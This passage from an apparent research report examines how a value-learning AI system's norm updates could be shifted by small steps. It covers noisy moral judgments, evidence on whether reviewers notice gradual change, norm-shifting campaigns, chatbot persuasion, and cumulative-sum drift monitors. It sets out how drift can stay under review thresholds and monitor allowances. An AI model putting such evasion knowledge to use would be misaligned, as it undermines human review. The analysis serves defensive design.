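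They also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether the person's way of deciding had changed. The models for two sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Splitting the participants at the middle on both measures put 147 people in a group with steady answers and steady models, and 153 in a group with unsteady answers and unsteady models. The remaining 104 were steady on only one measure. Many of the steadier people came to rely more on the fact that mattered most to them. Those who were unsteady on both measures kept changing how much weight they gave to different facts.

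This instability made people harder for AI models to predict. Neural networks trained on one person's choices had an average error rate 16 percentage points higher in the doubly unsteady group than in the doubly steady one. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's choices together. In the doubly unsteady group, networks trained on a single session generally became less accurate as more questions passed, and error clearly rose in three of four comparisons.

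The choices alone can't show why people changed. Someone who uses fewer facts by the fifth session may be tired, or may have worked out what matters to them. Keswani and colleagues note that giving extra weight to recent choices, as Son and colleagues do, could be right for a considered change of mind, while random changes call for training that resists noise. Choosing the right method therefore requires knowing which kind of change occurred.

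The experiment lasted only days, and the participants were not doctors. Fewer than a third of those who started gave enough valid answers to be included, and the people who stayed may differ from those who left. The study shows that repeated moral judgments are noisy over a short period, but it doesn't measure how fast a society's norms drift.

### One person's noise and a population's

A norm score is less noisy than individual answers. Individuals change their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time, but most of these changes cancel out in an average. Suppose 1,000 people each have a settled view and give the opposite answer 20 percent of the time, independently of one another. Their changes would typically move the average by about 1.3 points, or about 0.13 points with 100,000 people.

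Averaging does not remove every error. If 30 percent of people accept a practice and everyone gives the wrong answer 20 percent of the time, the average reading is 38 percent, because more people can slip from no to yes than from yes to no. A constant error rate wouldn't look like change. But if people became less careful and their error rate rose from 6 to 20 percent, the reading would climb from about 32 to 38 percent without anyone changing their mind. News events can also push many people's answers the same way at once, and a larger sample doesn't cancel that out either.

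An assistant that learns one person's values can't average over many people. Even 60 answers from someone who slips 20 percent of the time leave about 5 percentage points of noise in the estimate. The assistant's designers would have to set its alarm threshold well above that to avoid constant false alarms, so it would let through faster drift than a system based on large surveys would.

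## Whether people notice gradual change

The people who answer a value learner's surveys and the people who review its updates might not notice a slow change. If respondents judge a practice against what they have recently got used to, each small step shifts their standard along with the system's, and they resist the next step no more than the last. If reviewers overlook a gradual increase that they would have rejected had it happened all at once, having them periodically review the small updates may help a developer little.

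The usual image for both failings is the frog that sits in slowly heated water until it cooks. People also talk of a slippery slope when someone slides into wrongdoing by small steps, but that describes the wrongdoer rather than an observer. The experimental results differ for respondents, reviewers and wrongdoers.

### The penny-jar experiments

For years, the best-known evidence that people overlook gradual wrongdoing came from four laboratory experiments in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009). Vision research had found that people often miss slow changes right in front of them, and Gino and Bazerman asked whether people also miss gradual changes in others' dishonesty.

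In the first experiment, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar of pennies over 16 rounds. The jar always held about $10. Each photograph came with an estimate of the amount, and participants could approve it by signing a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 percent. For half of them, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by 40 cents a round and reached $14 in round 11. Both groups saw the same inflated estimates from then on.

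Over those last six rounds, participants who had watched the estimates rise gradually approved 52 percent of them, while those who had seen a sudden jump approved 24 percent. But the second group's approval rate rose from 3 percent in round 11 to 37 percent in round 16, so some people came to accept even a sudden change after a few rounds.

Participants who approved an inflated estimate may have noticed the inflation, because they could expect to profit from approving it anyway. They earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved. A computer checked one approval in ten and fined them $5 if the estimate was too far off. Approving a $14 estimate that was too far off would therefore earn them 56 cents against an expected fine of 50 cents, for an expected gain of 6 cents.

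The later experiments were meant to separate noticing from greed. In one, 74 people approved estimates for 12 rounds, then estimated the money in the last four jars themselves and were paid only for answers within 10 percent of the truth. Those who had seen the estimates rise gradually guessed $11.14 on average, and those who had seen them jump guessed $10.23. The gradual rise apparently changed what people believed, but it moved their guesses only about a quarter of the way from $10 to $14.

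In another experiment, half of the 148 participants received a flat fee whatever they decided. In that half, approval was 31 percent after a gradual rise and 16 percent after a jump. Across all participants, those in the gradual condition also decided faster, averaging 5.6 seconds against 7.4. They later produced fewer words connected with wrongdoing, such as "fraud", when completing fragments such as "FR _ _ _". Gino and Bazerman took this as a sign that the question of honesty had not fully come to mind.

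In the final experiment, which most closely resembled a reviewer's job, 65 people earned $1 for every correct verdict, so they had no reason to approve an inflated estimate. They approved 19 percent of the inflated estimates after a gradual rise and 3 percent after a jump. Even taken at face value, these figures mean that people paid for accuracy rejected about four in five of the inflated estimates that had risen gradually.

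The participants could also compare each estimate with the jar itself, which was in front of them in every round and always held about $10. A reviewer deciding whether 36 is an acceptable score for reading staff messages can compare it only with the previous score and perhaps a memory of earlier ones. Reviewers might therefore do worse than the participants, but the experiments can't establish that.

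### The failed replication

In February 2025, Bazerman withdrew his support for the paper. He did so on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who had published with Francesca Gino record what they know about the data behind their joint work. He wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it did not confirm the original results, and that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that he never had the raw data and lacks what he would need to reproduce the published results.

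In 2025 Gino became the first Harvard faculty member to lose tenure, after accusations of unethical behaviour that began in 2021, according to GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025). The published accusations concerned other papers, and Gino denies wrongdoing. The case against the penny-jar result rests on the replication, whether or not those accusations are true.

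Bazerman's statement gives no sample size or approval rates and refers readers elsewhere for the details. FORRT's atlas of replication attempts lists the paper with one failed replication on its page for the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, also without figures. A replication can fail by finding no difference, a much smaller difference than the original, or a difference in the opposite direction, so it is unclear from the verdict alone how differently people treated gradual and sudden change.

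Failed replications are common in this kind of research. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Only about half of the papers held up, although the new studies were typically large enough to be almost certain of detecting an effect of the original size. A single unreplicated experiment on gradual change therefore deserves roughly even odds of holding up, and much lower odds if its surviving defender has disowned it.

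None of this establishes that people do notice gradual wrongdoing. It removes the main reason for thinking that they don't.

### Auditors and the small first step

Auditors are a closer match for a developer's reviewers than students with a jar of pennies, because looking for irregularities is their job. Rose, Rose and colleagues (2020) studied both auditors and the people they audit in *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*. In their first study, working financial controllers and executive MBA students decided whether to misreport a company's earnings. In the slippery-slope condition, they first decided whether to break a minor rule in a way that would not harm investors. The researchers also varied whether the chief financial officer was kind to employees and relaxed about earnings, or the reverse.

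In the second study, auditors evaluated the executives' decisions under the same conditions. An earlier minor violation made no difference to their assessments, but they did see a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer set a negative tone. Yet in the first study, executives were willing to misreport under the kind chief financial officer, with or without the minor violation, and a negative tone did not make small lapses more likely to lead to misreporting. The auditors may therefore have been wrong to treat a negative tone as the warning sign.

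Auditors were no more lenient after a small first step, which counts against the idea that a gradual approach lulls the people who check. But they were no more suspicious either, which is worrying for a developer because a reviewer who infers nothing from an earlier small change will be little help against a campaign of small steps. The experiment also used only one small step before the serious one, while a campaign might take twenty, with no serious step at the end.

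### Doing wrong by degrees

The evidence that people slide into wrongdoing themselves is stronger, though also divided. In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) ran four studies in which people had repeated chances to cheat. The reward or opportunity for cheating increased gradually for some participants and all at once for others. The last round was the same for everyone, and those who had reached it gradually cheated the most.

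Welsh and colleagues explain the result as *moral disengagement*, in which people talk themselves out of the standards they would normally apply. Just before the final round, they asked participants how much they agreed with various justifications. Those in the gradual condition agreed more, and the people who agreed more went on to cheat more. The effect weakened when the researchers first put participants in a cautious frame of mind. To do this, they had participants complete words such as "vigilance" and write down an outcome they badly wanted to avoid and their plans for avoiding it.

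In *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (2025), Reeck and Ariely studied where a gradual slide into dishonesty can end. Their task showed 20 dots for one second in a box divided by a diagonal line, and participants indicated which side had more. Answering "right" paid 5 cents and answering "left" paid half a cent, regardless of which side had more dots. In an unpaid practice round, 36 students answered "right" on 9 percent of the trials where the left side had more dots. When money was at stake, they did so on 51 percent. Nineteen of them eventually stopped answering "left" for the rest of the task. They stopped after about 41 of the 100 trials on average, and from then on they answered much faster, as if they no longer looked at the dots before deciding.

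Rewards in that task did not rise, so the experiment shows dishonesty becoming a habit rather than small steps leading to large ones. Reeck and Ariely examined gradual change by reanalysing data from earlier published research. They found that a gradual increase made the switch to constant cheating more likely, and that moral disengagement accounted for part of the link. Because the data were not new, this finding adds to what is known about the earlier experiments but does not independently confirm them.

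Four other experiments, reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), found the opposite. They compared people who could engage in severe corruption straight away with people who had first engaged in minor forms. Severe corruption was more likely when the opportunity came abruptly. The payoffs were the same in both conditions, and differences in how people judged the acts did not explain the result. This may be because people have to excuse a single serious act only once, but need a new excuse at each stage of a gradual process.

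These findings may both be right. Participants in *The Slippery Slope* faced growing rewards or opportunities for one kind of cheating, while those in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* faced acts of different severity. People may drift into worse behaviour more easily when every step looks like more of the same than when the next step is recognisably worse. If so, the smooth scale of a norm score would help a campaigner, but that is a guess from two sets of laboratory games.

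These studies concern people's own conduct, not how people watch others. They matter to a value learner because many survey respondents take part in the practices they are asked about. Suppose a manager opens one employee's messages to find a missing invoice, later looks through the messages of someone who is often late, and after a year reads everybody's. If the manager justifies each step, as the participants in *The Slippery Slope* did, the manager may tell a pollster that reading staff messages is acceptable. The norm score would then rise because the respondent's opinion had changed, even if no reviewer had missed anything. The experiments measured cheating for small sums, so it is an inference that people's own conduct affects what they say is acceptable in general.

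### Unusual weather and a standard that moves

Research on the weather gives much better evidence of how the public's sense of what is normal changes. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich, Lehner and co-authors, 2019) uses more than 2 billion social media posts from the continental United States. It compares how much people in each county talked about the weather in each week of the year with how unusual the temperature was by local standards. Because some places had warmed or cooled more than others over the previous decades, the researchers could work out which past years people were treating as normal.

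Moore and colleagues found that people quickly commented less on a temperature as they experienced it repeatedly. People judged temperatures against the weather of roughly the previous two to eight years, and the longer historical record had little influence. When the researchers combined this shifting standard with climate projections, they found that temperatures would seem close to normal throughout the twenty-first century, despite large absolute increases.

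Here people's baseline moves, as the learner's does. If a place warms by 0.03 degrees a year and residents compare each year with remembered weather that is, on average, five years old, the weather will seem only about 0.15 degrees warmer than normal, even after 50 years have made the place 1.5 degrees warmer.

Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of the posts. Extreme temperatures continued to make people as unhappy as before, even after people stopped remarking on the weather. If they had adapted to the temperatures, their discomfort should have faded along with their comments.

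Silence may be a poor sign of acceptance for a value learner to rely on. If it becomes common for managers to read employees' messages, employees might stop complaining within a few years and still hate it. A developer who took the drop in complaints as evidence of a new norm would wrongly record that employees had accepted the practice. To guard against this, the developer could survey people about how they feel when a manager reads their messages, as well as whether they find it acceptable. A widening gap between the two answers would be a reason to wait before recording a new norm.

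The comparison with weather has limits, because people can argue against a change in social norms, vote against it, or be persuaded by a campaign to accept it. Posts also show only what people chose to mention, and someone may notice a change without posting about it. Some evidence about noticing itself comes from a survey cited by Liu, Snell and colleagues in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*. Many Floridians in the survey could not detect how temperatures had risen over five years, and their politics and personal beliefs influenced their sense of risk more than the actual change did.

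Sharp events affect people's perceptions more than gradual change does. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* analyzed 1,605 survey responses and found that people whose area had more record-breaking days in 2022 were more likely to think daytime heat had been worse than in earlier years. The records had no clear effect on most other perceptions, such as of floods or wildfires. Even for heat, the effect was small. Ten extra record days were associated with a rise of less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

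### Standards that tighten

A shifting standard can become stricter as well as more lenient. Psychologists have found that when examples of something become rare, people often widen their idea of it, an effect known as *prevalence-induced concept change*. In one experiment, participants asked to pick out blue dots began to call purple dots blue as blue ones became rarer. Other participants began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to judge innocuous requests unethical when unethical requests became rare.

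People widened the concept even when the researchers warned them that this might happen, or instructed and paid them to resist it.

People can become stricter as bad cases become rarer, which is the opposite of the boiling frog story, in which gradual change goes unnoticed. If employers almost entirely stopped reading private messages, the public might start objecting to milder practices, such as checking when an employee was last online. The norm score for those practices would then fall even though nobody had campaigned against them. Reviewers who see almost only harmless updates for months may also start refusing ones they would once have approved. If the shift also works in reverse, an actor could exploit it by sending reviewers many outrageous proposals so that a moderate one seemed harmless by comparison.

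Both this effect and the weather findings fit a simpler account than blindness to slow change. People judge a case partly against others they have recently seen, so their standard shifts in a direction that depends on what they see more of. The failure of warnings and payments to prevent this suggests that telling reviewers to watch for gradual drift will not be enough to keep their standard steady.

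### Putting the whole record in front of people

There is therefore fairly good evidence that members of the public relying only on memory miss gradual change, at least in the weather. Little evidence still supports this for reviewers whose job is to be careful. One attempt to replicate the penny-jar result failed, and the auditors were indifferent to a small first step, which is not what we would expect from either a lulled reviewer or a watchful one. No experiment covered here asked people to review changes to a social norm.

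A developer can show reviewers the past, so they need not rely on memory. Liu and colleagues tested how much the form of the display matters. They told 799 people about an invented town with cold winters and a lake for skating, then gave each person one chart covering 1939 to 2019. The chart showed either the average winter temperature for each year or only whether the lake had frozen. The researchers matched the charts in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

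Participants who saw the lake chart rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. They also thought the temperature had changed more, although their chart contained no temperatures. The difference appeared again in a repeat with 440 people, in a version with a trend line through the temperatures, and in a test using real lake records.

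Liu and colleagues looked for the reason in a further experiment with 398 people, asking whether the data contained a point at which the pattern clearly shifted. The underlying trend was steady in every chart, so no such point existed, but 73 percent of those who saw the lake chart and 56 percent of those who saw the temperature chart thought there was one. People who believed in a shift also rated the impact higher. A statistical model built to find sudden changes was also more likely to detect a false shift in the yes-or-no data. A slow rise in temperature can pass for ordinary variation around an average, whereas a run of frozen winters followed by a run of unfrozen ones looks like two different periods.

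*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), the version of the study published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, stresses that the method does not depend on picking convenient data, since both charts reflect equivalent trends. The method still works partly by creating the illusion that slow change is sudden. That may suit a public campaign, but it could mislead a reviewer who has to tell manipulation from innocent drift, because the reviewer may look for someone who caused the apparent jump.

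People who saw the temperature charts still rated the impact at 6.6 out of 10, so they had noticed the trend. The lake and temperature charts both showed eighty years on one page, which made the gradual change visible, but the type of chart affected how serious it seemed. For a developer, giving reviewers the full history of a held norm probably matters more than how the chart presents it.

A yes-or-no chart could even hide a campaign if the developer chose the wrong question. Suppose reviewers see only whether most people accept that employers may read staff messages. If the held norm starts at 30 and rises by 3 points a quarter, the chart shows "no" for six updates while the norm climbs to 48, and changes only at the seventh. Lakes give earlier warning because winters vary a lot, so a warming lake starts to miss the occasional freeze long before it stops freezing. A developer could get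 a similar effect by giving the system the same 100 workplace requests every quarter, from trivial to outrageous, and charting which ones it agrees to help with, because the answers would change one by one as the norm moved.

A count of record highs would be another simple way to show gradual change. If opinion is flat and the readings vary only by chance, a quarterly poll will produce about four record highs in ten years, including the first reading. If opinion rises by one percentage point a quarter, polls of 1,000 people will produce more than 20. Each new high may be only slightly above the last and easy to dismiss, but a reviewer who saw the count would have a reason to look at the whole series.

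## Whether an organised actor can shift a norm step by step

Even if nobody notices the small steps, someone has to bring them about. The employers' association in the worked example would have to shift opinion on reading staff messages up to 20 times. Governments and coordinated groups sometimes change norms on purpose, as *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) notes, although much norm change has no organiser. It is less clear whether anyone can do this through a long series of small planned steps. Most of the evidence comes from politics.

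### Asking for far more, or for slightly more

Campaigners disagree about how best to move the Overton window. According to Conceptually's *Overton window*, Joseph Overton thought that pushing for extreme positions changed public opinion more effectively than asking for small but gradually larger shifts. Under the first strategy, the employers' association would argue from the start that employers may read everything on any phone used for work. Under the second, it would ask for access during fraud investigations, then during any disciplinary case, then whenever a manager had a reason.

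The first strategy has two versions. The Mackinac Center's idea was to argue consistently for an unpopular policy, backed by research, until it became popular, according to the Center for New Liberalism's *The Myth of the Overton Window*. In the other version, campaigners make an extreme demand so that a lesser one looks moderate. Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* calls this a "mutant" form of the idea and compares it to the absurdly large soda at a cinema that makes the medium seem sensible. Beautiful Trouble's *Use your radical fringe to shift the Overton window*, written for activists, recommends pushing the far edge of what people accept so that fringe ideas come to seem like common sense. None of these accounts measures which version works better.

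Of the two strategies, only asking for slightly more each time fits a salami campaign, because it divides the change into parts that can each pass, while an open call for total access reveals the whole change at once. The update filter would still treat both alike: if an extreme demand happened to raise acceptance by 2 points a quarter, the system would adopt every rise without review.

### Challenge, fear and relief

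Most voters dislike attacks on democratic norms, yet some politicians who make such attacks gain support. Grillo and Prato, in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, explain this with a mathematical model of an incumbent politician and the voters. Events happen in this order:

1. The incumbent either respects a democratic norm or challenges it, for example by defying a court.
2. After a challenge, voters fear that worse is coming and lower their expectations.
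3. The incumbent either goes all the way or stops short.
4. Voters compare the outcome with what they expected. If the incumbent has stopped short, they feel relief, and support rises.

Let *u* be the value of the outcome to a voter, *e* the value the voter expected after the challenge, and *η* the weight of relief or disappointment. The voter's satisfaction is then:

satisfaction = *u* + *η*(*u* − *e*)

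In an invented example, a voter values respect for the norm at 20, a partial violation at −12 and a full violation at −60, and *η* is 1. After the challenge, the voter thinks a full violation is 75 percent likely and a partial one 25 percent likely, so *e* is 0.75 × (−60) + 0.25 × (−12), or −48. If the incumbent stops at a partial violation, the outcome is 36 better than expected, and satisfaction is −12 + 36 = 24. Satisfaction would have been only 20 if the incumbent had left the norm alone.

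The tactic works only if voters are unsure of the incumbent's aims. A voter who knew that the incumbent would stop short would expect −12, get −12 and feel no relief. For voters to fear something worse, some politicians in the same position must be willing to go all the way. Grillo and Prato argue that weak parties make the tactic easier, because voters can use a strong party's programme to judge what its leader is likely to do. Relief also has to matter enough to voters. With the numbers above, no incumbent would challenge the norm and then stop short if *η* were below 0.25.

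Grillo and Prato illustrate the pattern with opinion polls. In August 2019 Boris Johnson's government obtained a five-week suspension of the British Parliament, which 46 percent of the public opposed and 30 percent supported. Johnson's net approval fell from −7 in late July to −18 in mid-September. The Supreme Court then ruled the suspension unlawful, Johnson promised to respect the ruling, and by the end of October his net approval had risen to +2. The sequence fits the model, but Johnson also reached a Brexit agreement with the European Union that October, which may explain much of the recovery. In Poland in 2016, the ruling party let a bill to ban elective abortions advance, then withdrew its support after mass protests. Support for the party fell from about 40 percent to 35 and then recovered to 38, still below where it started.

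The model is a seriously limited analogy for a salami campaign. It has two stages rather than dozens, and it starts with the threatening move, while a salami campaign starts small. Repeating the tactic would probably weaken it, because voters who had watched several retreats would expect another. The model also explains support for a politician, whereas a norm score measures acceptance of a practice. Most voters in the model still dislike the partial violation. Similarly, if the employers' association threatened to read messages on employees' personal phones and then settled for work phones, employees might be relieved without finding it any more acceptable to read messages on work phones.

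### Models with more steps

*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reviews other models, some of which come closer to a salami campaign. In one, a leader repeatedly asks for wider powers, and another body, such as a legislature, can refuse. That body may agree because it might want the leader to have those powers in a future emergency. Once it has agreed, a later refusal still leaves the leader with the powers already granted, so the leader can ask for more each time. The update filter has the same weakness, because refusing one step doesn't undo the earlier ones.

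In another model, an incumbent gradually tilts elections in their own favour. Voters can see this, but they keep voting for the incumbent if he or she is popular enough, because the likely alternative is worse.

In a third model, voters can't tell a leader who wants power for its own sake from one who only wants to change policy, so they accept reforms up to a certain size. In one outcome, both kinds of leader propose the largest reform that voters will accept. Voters could set a lower limit to keep out the would-be autocrat, but would then lose some policy changes they want. A developer deciding whether to lower the review threshold faces a similar trade-off.

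These models show that norms can erode gradually even when everyone acts sensibly, but not how often this happens or whether norms outside politics can erode the same way.

### How voters react to a series of violations

Many experiments on this subject show people a candidate who has violated a democratic norm and ask them to vote once. Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, objects that real erosion happens in steps and is carried out by politicians already in office. Voters who let the first violation pass may be waiting to see what the politician does next.

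Yeung asked 4,234 American adults to imagine a governor who shared their party and policy views. In the story, the governor took six actions, three months apart, and after each one the participants said whether they would vote to remove the governor. Three groups saw six violations of democratic norms, which people in an earlier survey had rated for harm to democracy. The mildest was barring election officials from accepting money from non-profit organisations, and the most severe was proposing to abolish a bipartisan election commission. One group saw the violations in rising order of harm, one in falling order and one in mixed order. A fourth group saw six controversial actions that violated no democratic norm, such as vetoing a bill.

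Starting with small violations delayed votes to remove the governor. After the first action, 30 percent of the rising-order group voted for removal, compared with 52 percent of the falling-order group, but the difference had disappeared by the sixth action. In each of the three groups that saw violations, 18 to 19 percent of people never voted for removal, compared with 40 percent in the group that saw none.

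The rising order did not clearly outperform the mixed order, so avoiding a severe first move may matter more than increasing severity gradually. Yeung suggests that some people may add up violations until the total passes a personal limit. If so, these people are an obstacle to a campaign of small steps even when the update filter doesn't track cumulative change.

The falling order did worst, which fits poorly with the idea that a politician benefits from starting with something severe and then easing off. This doesn't directly test Grillo and Prato's model, though, because Yeung's governor kept committing violations instead of backing down.

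The experiment probably made resistance easier than it is in real life. Participants read all six actions in one sitting, in neutral language, and had no attachment to the invented governor. The actions also differed little in perceived harm, with average ratings between 50 and 68 on a scale of about 100 points. Six steps are far fewer than the 20 in the worked example, and voting to remove a politician differs from telling a pollster that a practice is unacceptable.

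### When norms jump

A campaign to shift a norm by small steps needs opinion to move gradually, but norms often change suddenly. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* gives the example of handshakes, which people came to see as inappropriate when COVID-19 broke out. Researchers often explain such jumps with a *tipping point*. Because people want to fit in, few switch until enough others have, and then the rest follow quickly.

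In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a committed minority could change an established norm. They put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, participants met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added a minority who always used a different name.

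In the five groups where this minority made up less than 25 percent of the group, an average of 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where it made up between 25 and 31 percent, at least 72 percent of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 percent figure is not universal. Their participants had no moral stake in what a face was called, and the payments strongly rewarded conformity. In *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025) reviewed simulations and real-world studies. They found an average tipping point of 24 percent in the simulations and 27 percent in the real-world studies, within a range of 10 to 43 percent. They describe rapid change as possible in some populations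 but not inevitable.

A practice with a norm score of 30 has not necessarily passed its tipping point. Centola's minority never wavered, but many of the 30 percent who accept employers reading staff messages may not care enough to persuade anyone.

A sudden jump in acceptance would exceed the review threshold. Suppose acceptance rises from 30 to 80 along a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve often used to model how new behaviour spreads. Unless the whole change took more than about four and a half years, acceptance would rise by more than 3 points a quarter at its steepest, giving reviewers a chance to examine it. They might still approve the change if it looked broad and lasting.

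What the system measures also matters. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* reports a laboratory experiment in which people's preferences changed gradually, but pressure to conform could keep the old norm in place. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* describes simulations of the same kind of model. Groups almost always abandoned the norm when less than about 35 percent of people had to change first, and the chance of abandoning it fell quickly to zero above that level.

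A value learner that observed only behaviour might therefore detect no change for years and then a sudden jump. One that surveyed people privately might record a slow rise, which the filter would let through. Private surveys probably measure opinion more accurately, but they could also let a change escape review that reviewers would otherwise have examined.

### Stalls and backlash

A series of steps can also stop partway. *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions* (Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues, 2025) models when a milder practice helps a society to abandon a harmful one and when it becomes the new norm instead. People in the model disapprove more of a practice the further it is from their own. In the simplest version, the halfway practice can be a stepping stone only if the two smaller moves together draw no more disapproval than the whole move made at once.

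*A Stepping Stone Approach to Understanding Harmful Norms* (2021), an earlier version of the research, applies the model to female genital cutting in Somalia. Until the late 1980s, virtually all girls who were cut underwent the most invasive form. A sharp rather than gradual switch to a less invasive form began in the early 1990s, around the time religious leaders, following human-rights campaigns, turned against the older practice. The evidence suggests that some communities may abandon cutting altogether, while others may stay with the less invasive form.

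Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect tipping* that stepwise routes can sometimes be easier than direct ones in simulated populations of AI agents, but such routes were rare and could get stuck midway. For the employers' association, getting stuck might mean that people came to accept access during fraud investigations but saw no reason to go further.

Campaigns can also provoke resistance, and *Social norm change*, an overview of research in the field, notes that some attempts to change norms backfire. In March 2019 Turkey's ruling party narrowly lost Istanbul's mayoral election. The electoral council annulled the result at the party's request, and the opposition won the rerun by a much larger margin. But backlash can be incomplete or late. President Erdoğan's net approval was positive again within months of the rerun, and he later won another presidential election. In Poland,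 voters re-elected the ruling party's ally as president in 2020 and removed the party from government only in 2023, with a record turnout.

The update filter could weaken the effect of a backlash. Suppose the employers' association has moved the held norm from 30 to 39, and public anger then pushes acceptance down to 25 and keeps it there. The 14-point fall exceeds the review threshold, so the system keeps acting on 39 until reviewers decide, even though the association's increases took effect without human approval.

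### Lasting change from short conversations

An organised actor might also try to change people's minds one at a time. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could do this. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight situations, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the situation again.

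In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot tried to change the participant's judgment. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if the rating was below 5. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven people rated the situations again about two weeks later.

| What the chatbot did | People | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later |
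|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatted about neutral topics | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shifts did not fade in the two weeks after the conversation. They had grown by the end of that time, but the increase was small enough to be chance. Effects on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved were weaker and less consistent.

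Teng and colleagues didn't tell participants what the chatbot was trying to do, and they conclude that participants remained unaware of it. Their evidence is that people rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, because someone can like a chatbot and still realise it is arguing for a position.

The chatbot also always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. The comparison conversations weren't about morals, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot is more persuasive than a person making the same arguments.

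A change that lasts may still result from manipulation, so passing an update filter's persistence requirement doesn't show that people changed their minds without interference.

The experiment doesn't show that anyone could move a norm score this way. The sample was small and young, and two weeks is much shorter than the three months between surveys. The chatbot also made strict people more lenient and lenient people stricter, so some of its effects would cancel out in a population average. To raise acceptance of reading staff messages, the employers' association would have to push many people in the same direction, while its opponents could use chatbots of their own.

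## Monitors that add up small changes

However small the employers' association keeps each step, the steps must add up to the large change it wants. A *cumulative-drift monitor* therefore adds up changes over time and raises an alarm when the sum is large, even if every change was small enough to pass without review.

### The cumulative sum test

The standard version is the *cumulative sum test*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Applied to a norm score, it takes the change since the last quarterly survey, subtracts a fixed allowance *k*, and adds the result to a running sum. The sum never goes below zero. If *S* is the sum and *x* the latest change, the rule is:

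new *S* = *S* + *x* − *k*, or 0 if that is negative

The monitor raises an alarm when *S* rises above a fixed level *h*.

The allowance prevents very slow movement from adding up to an alarm. Without the floor at zero, quiet periods would offset later increases. For example, with an allowance of half a point, ten years of unchanged opinion would leave the sum at −20, and the score could then rise by more than 20 points before the monitor raised an alarm.

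Suppose *k* is 0.5, *h* is 4, and acceptance of employers reading staff messages rises by 1 point a quarter. Each quarter adds half a point to the sum, which passes 4 in the ninth quarter and sets off the alarm. By then, acceptance has risen from 30 to 39. Without the monitor, the same drift took the held norm to 69 in ten years. At 3 points a quarter, the fastest steady rise the update filter lets through, the alarm goes off in the second quarter.

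A drift of 0.5 points a quarter never raises the alarm. The allowance cancels each change, so the sum stays at zero while acceptance rises 20 points in ten years. Like the alarms on smoothed estimates, CUSUM therefore misses drift that is slow enough, but its limit is much lower than most of theirs.

This monitor detects only increases. To detect someone pushing a norm down, the developer would run a second monitor with the signs reversed.

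### The price of a quick alarm

Engineers describe how often a monitor raises false alarms by its *average run length*, the average number of readings before it raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) gives the false-alarm rate as one divided by this number. Raising *h* or *k* reduces false alarms but also delays real ones.

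The table shows approximate figures for the worked example if pollsters question 1,000 people a quarter. The last column shows the case where true acceptance stays at 30 percent.

| Allowance *k* | Alarm level *h* | Alarm when opinion rises 1 point a quarter | Silent drift over ten years | One false alarm in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 9th quarter | 20 points | 11 years |
| 0.5 | 6 | 13th quarter | 20 points | 200 years |
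| 0.25 | 4 | 6th quarter | 10 points | 6 years |
| 0.25 | 6 | 9th quarter | 10 points | 85 years |

Raising the alarm level from 4 to 6 in the first row delays the alarm by a year and makes false alarms nearly twenty times rarer. In a system that tracks 2,000 practices in 50 countries, false alarms would fall from more than 2,000 a quarter to about 120.

Sampling errors mostly cancel when the monitor adds up changes between polls. If one poll comes out 2 points too high, the next change will probably be about 2 points too low. Over any stretch of years, the sum of the changes contains only the errors of the first and last polls. Lasting errors don't cancel, so if the pollster rewords the question and readings jump by 5 points, the monitor counts the jump as a change in opinion.

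The last row looks better than the first in every column where they differ, but it has a drawback that the table doesn't show. With an allowance of 0.25, any steady rise of more than 1 point a year eventually sets off the alarm, and many innocent changes in opinion are probably that fast. Those alarms are accurate, because the score really has moved, but somebody still has to examine them.

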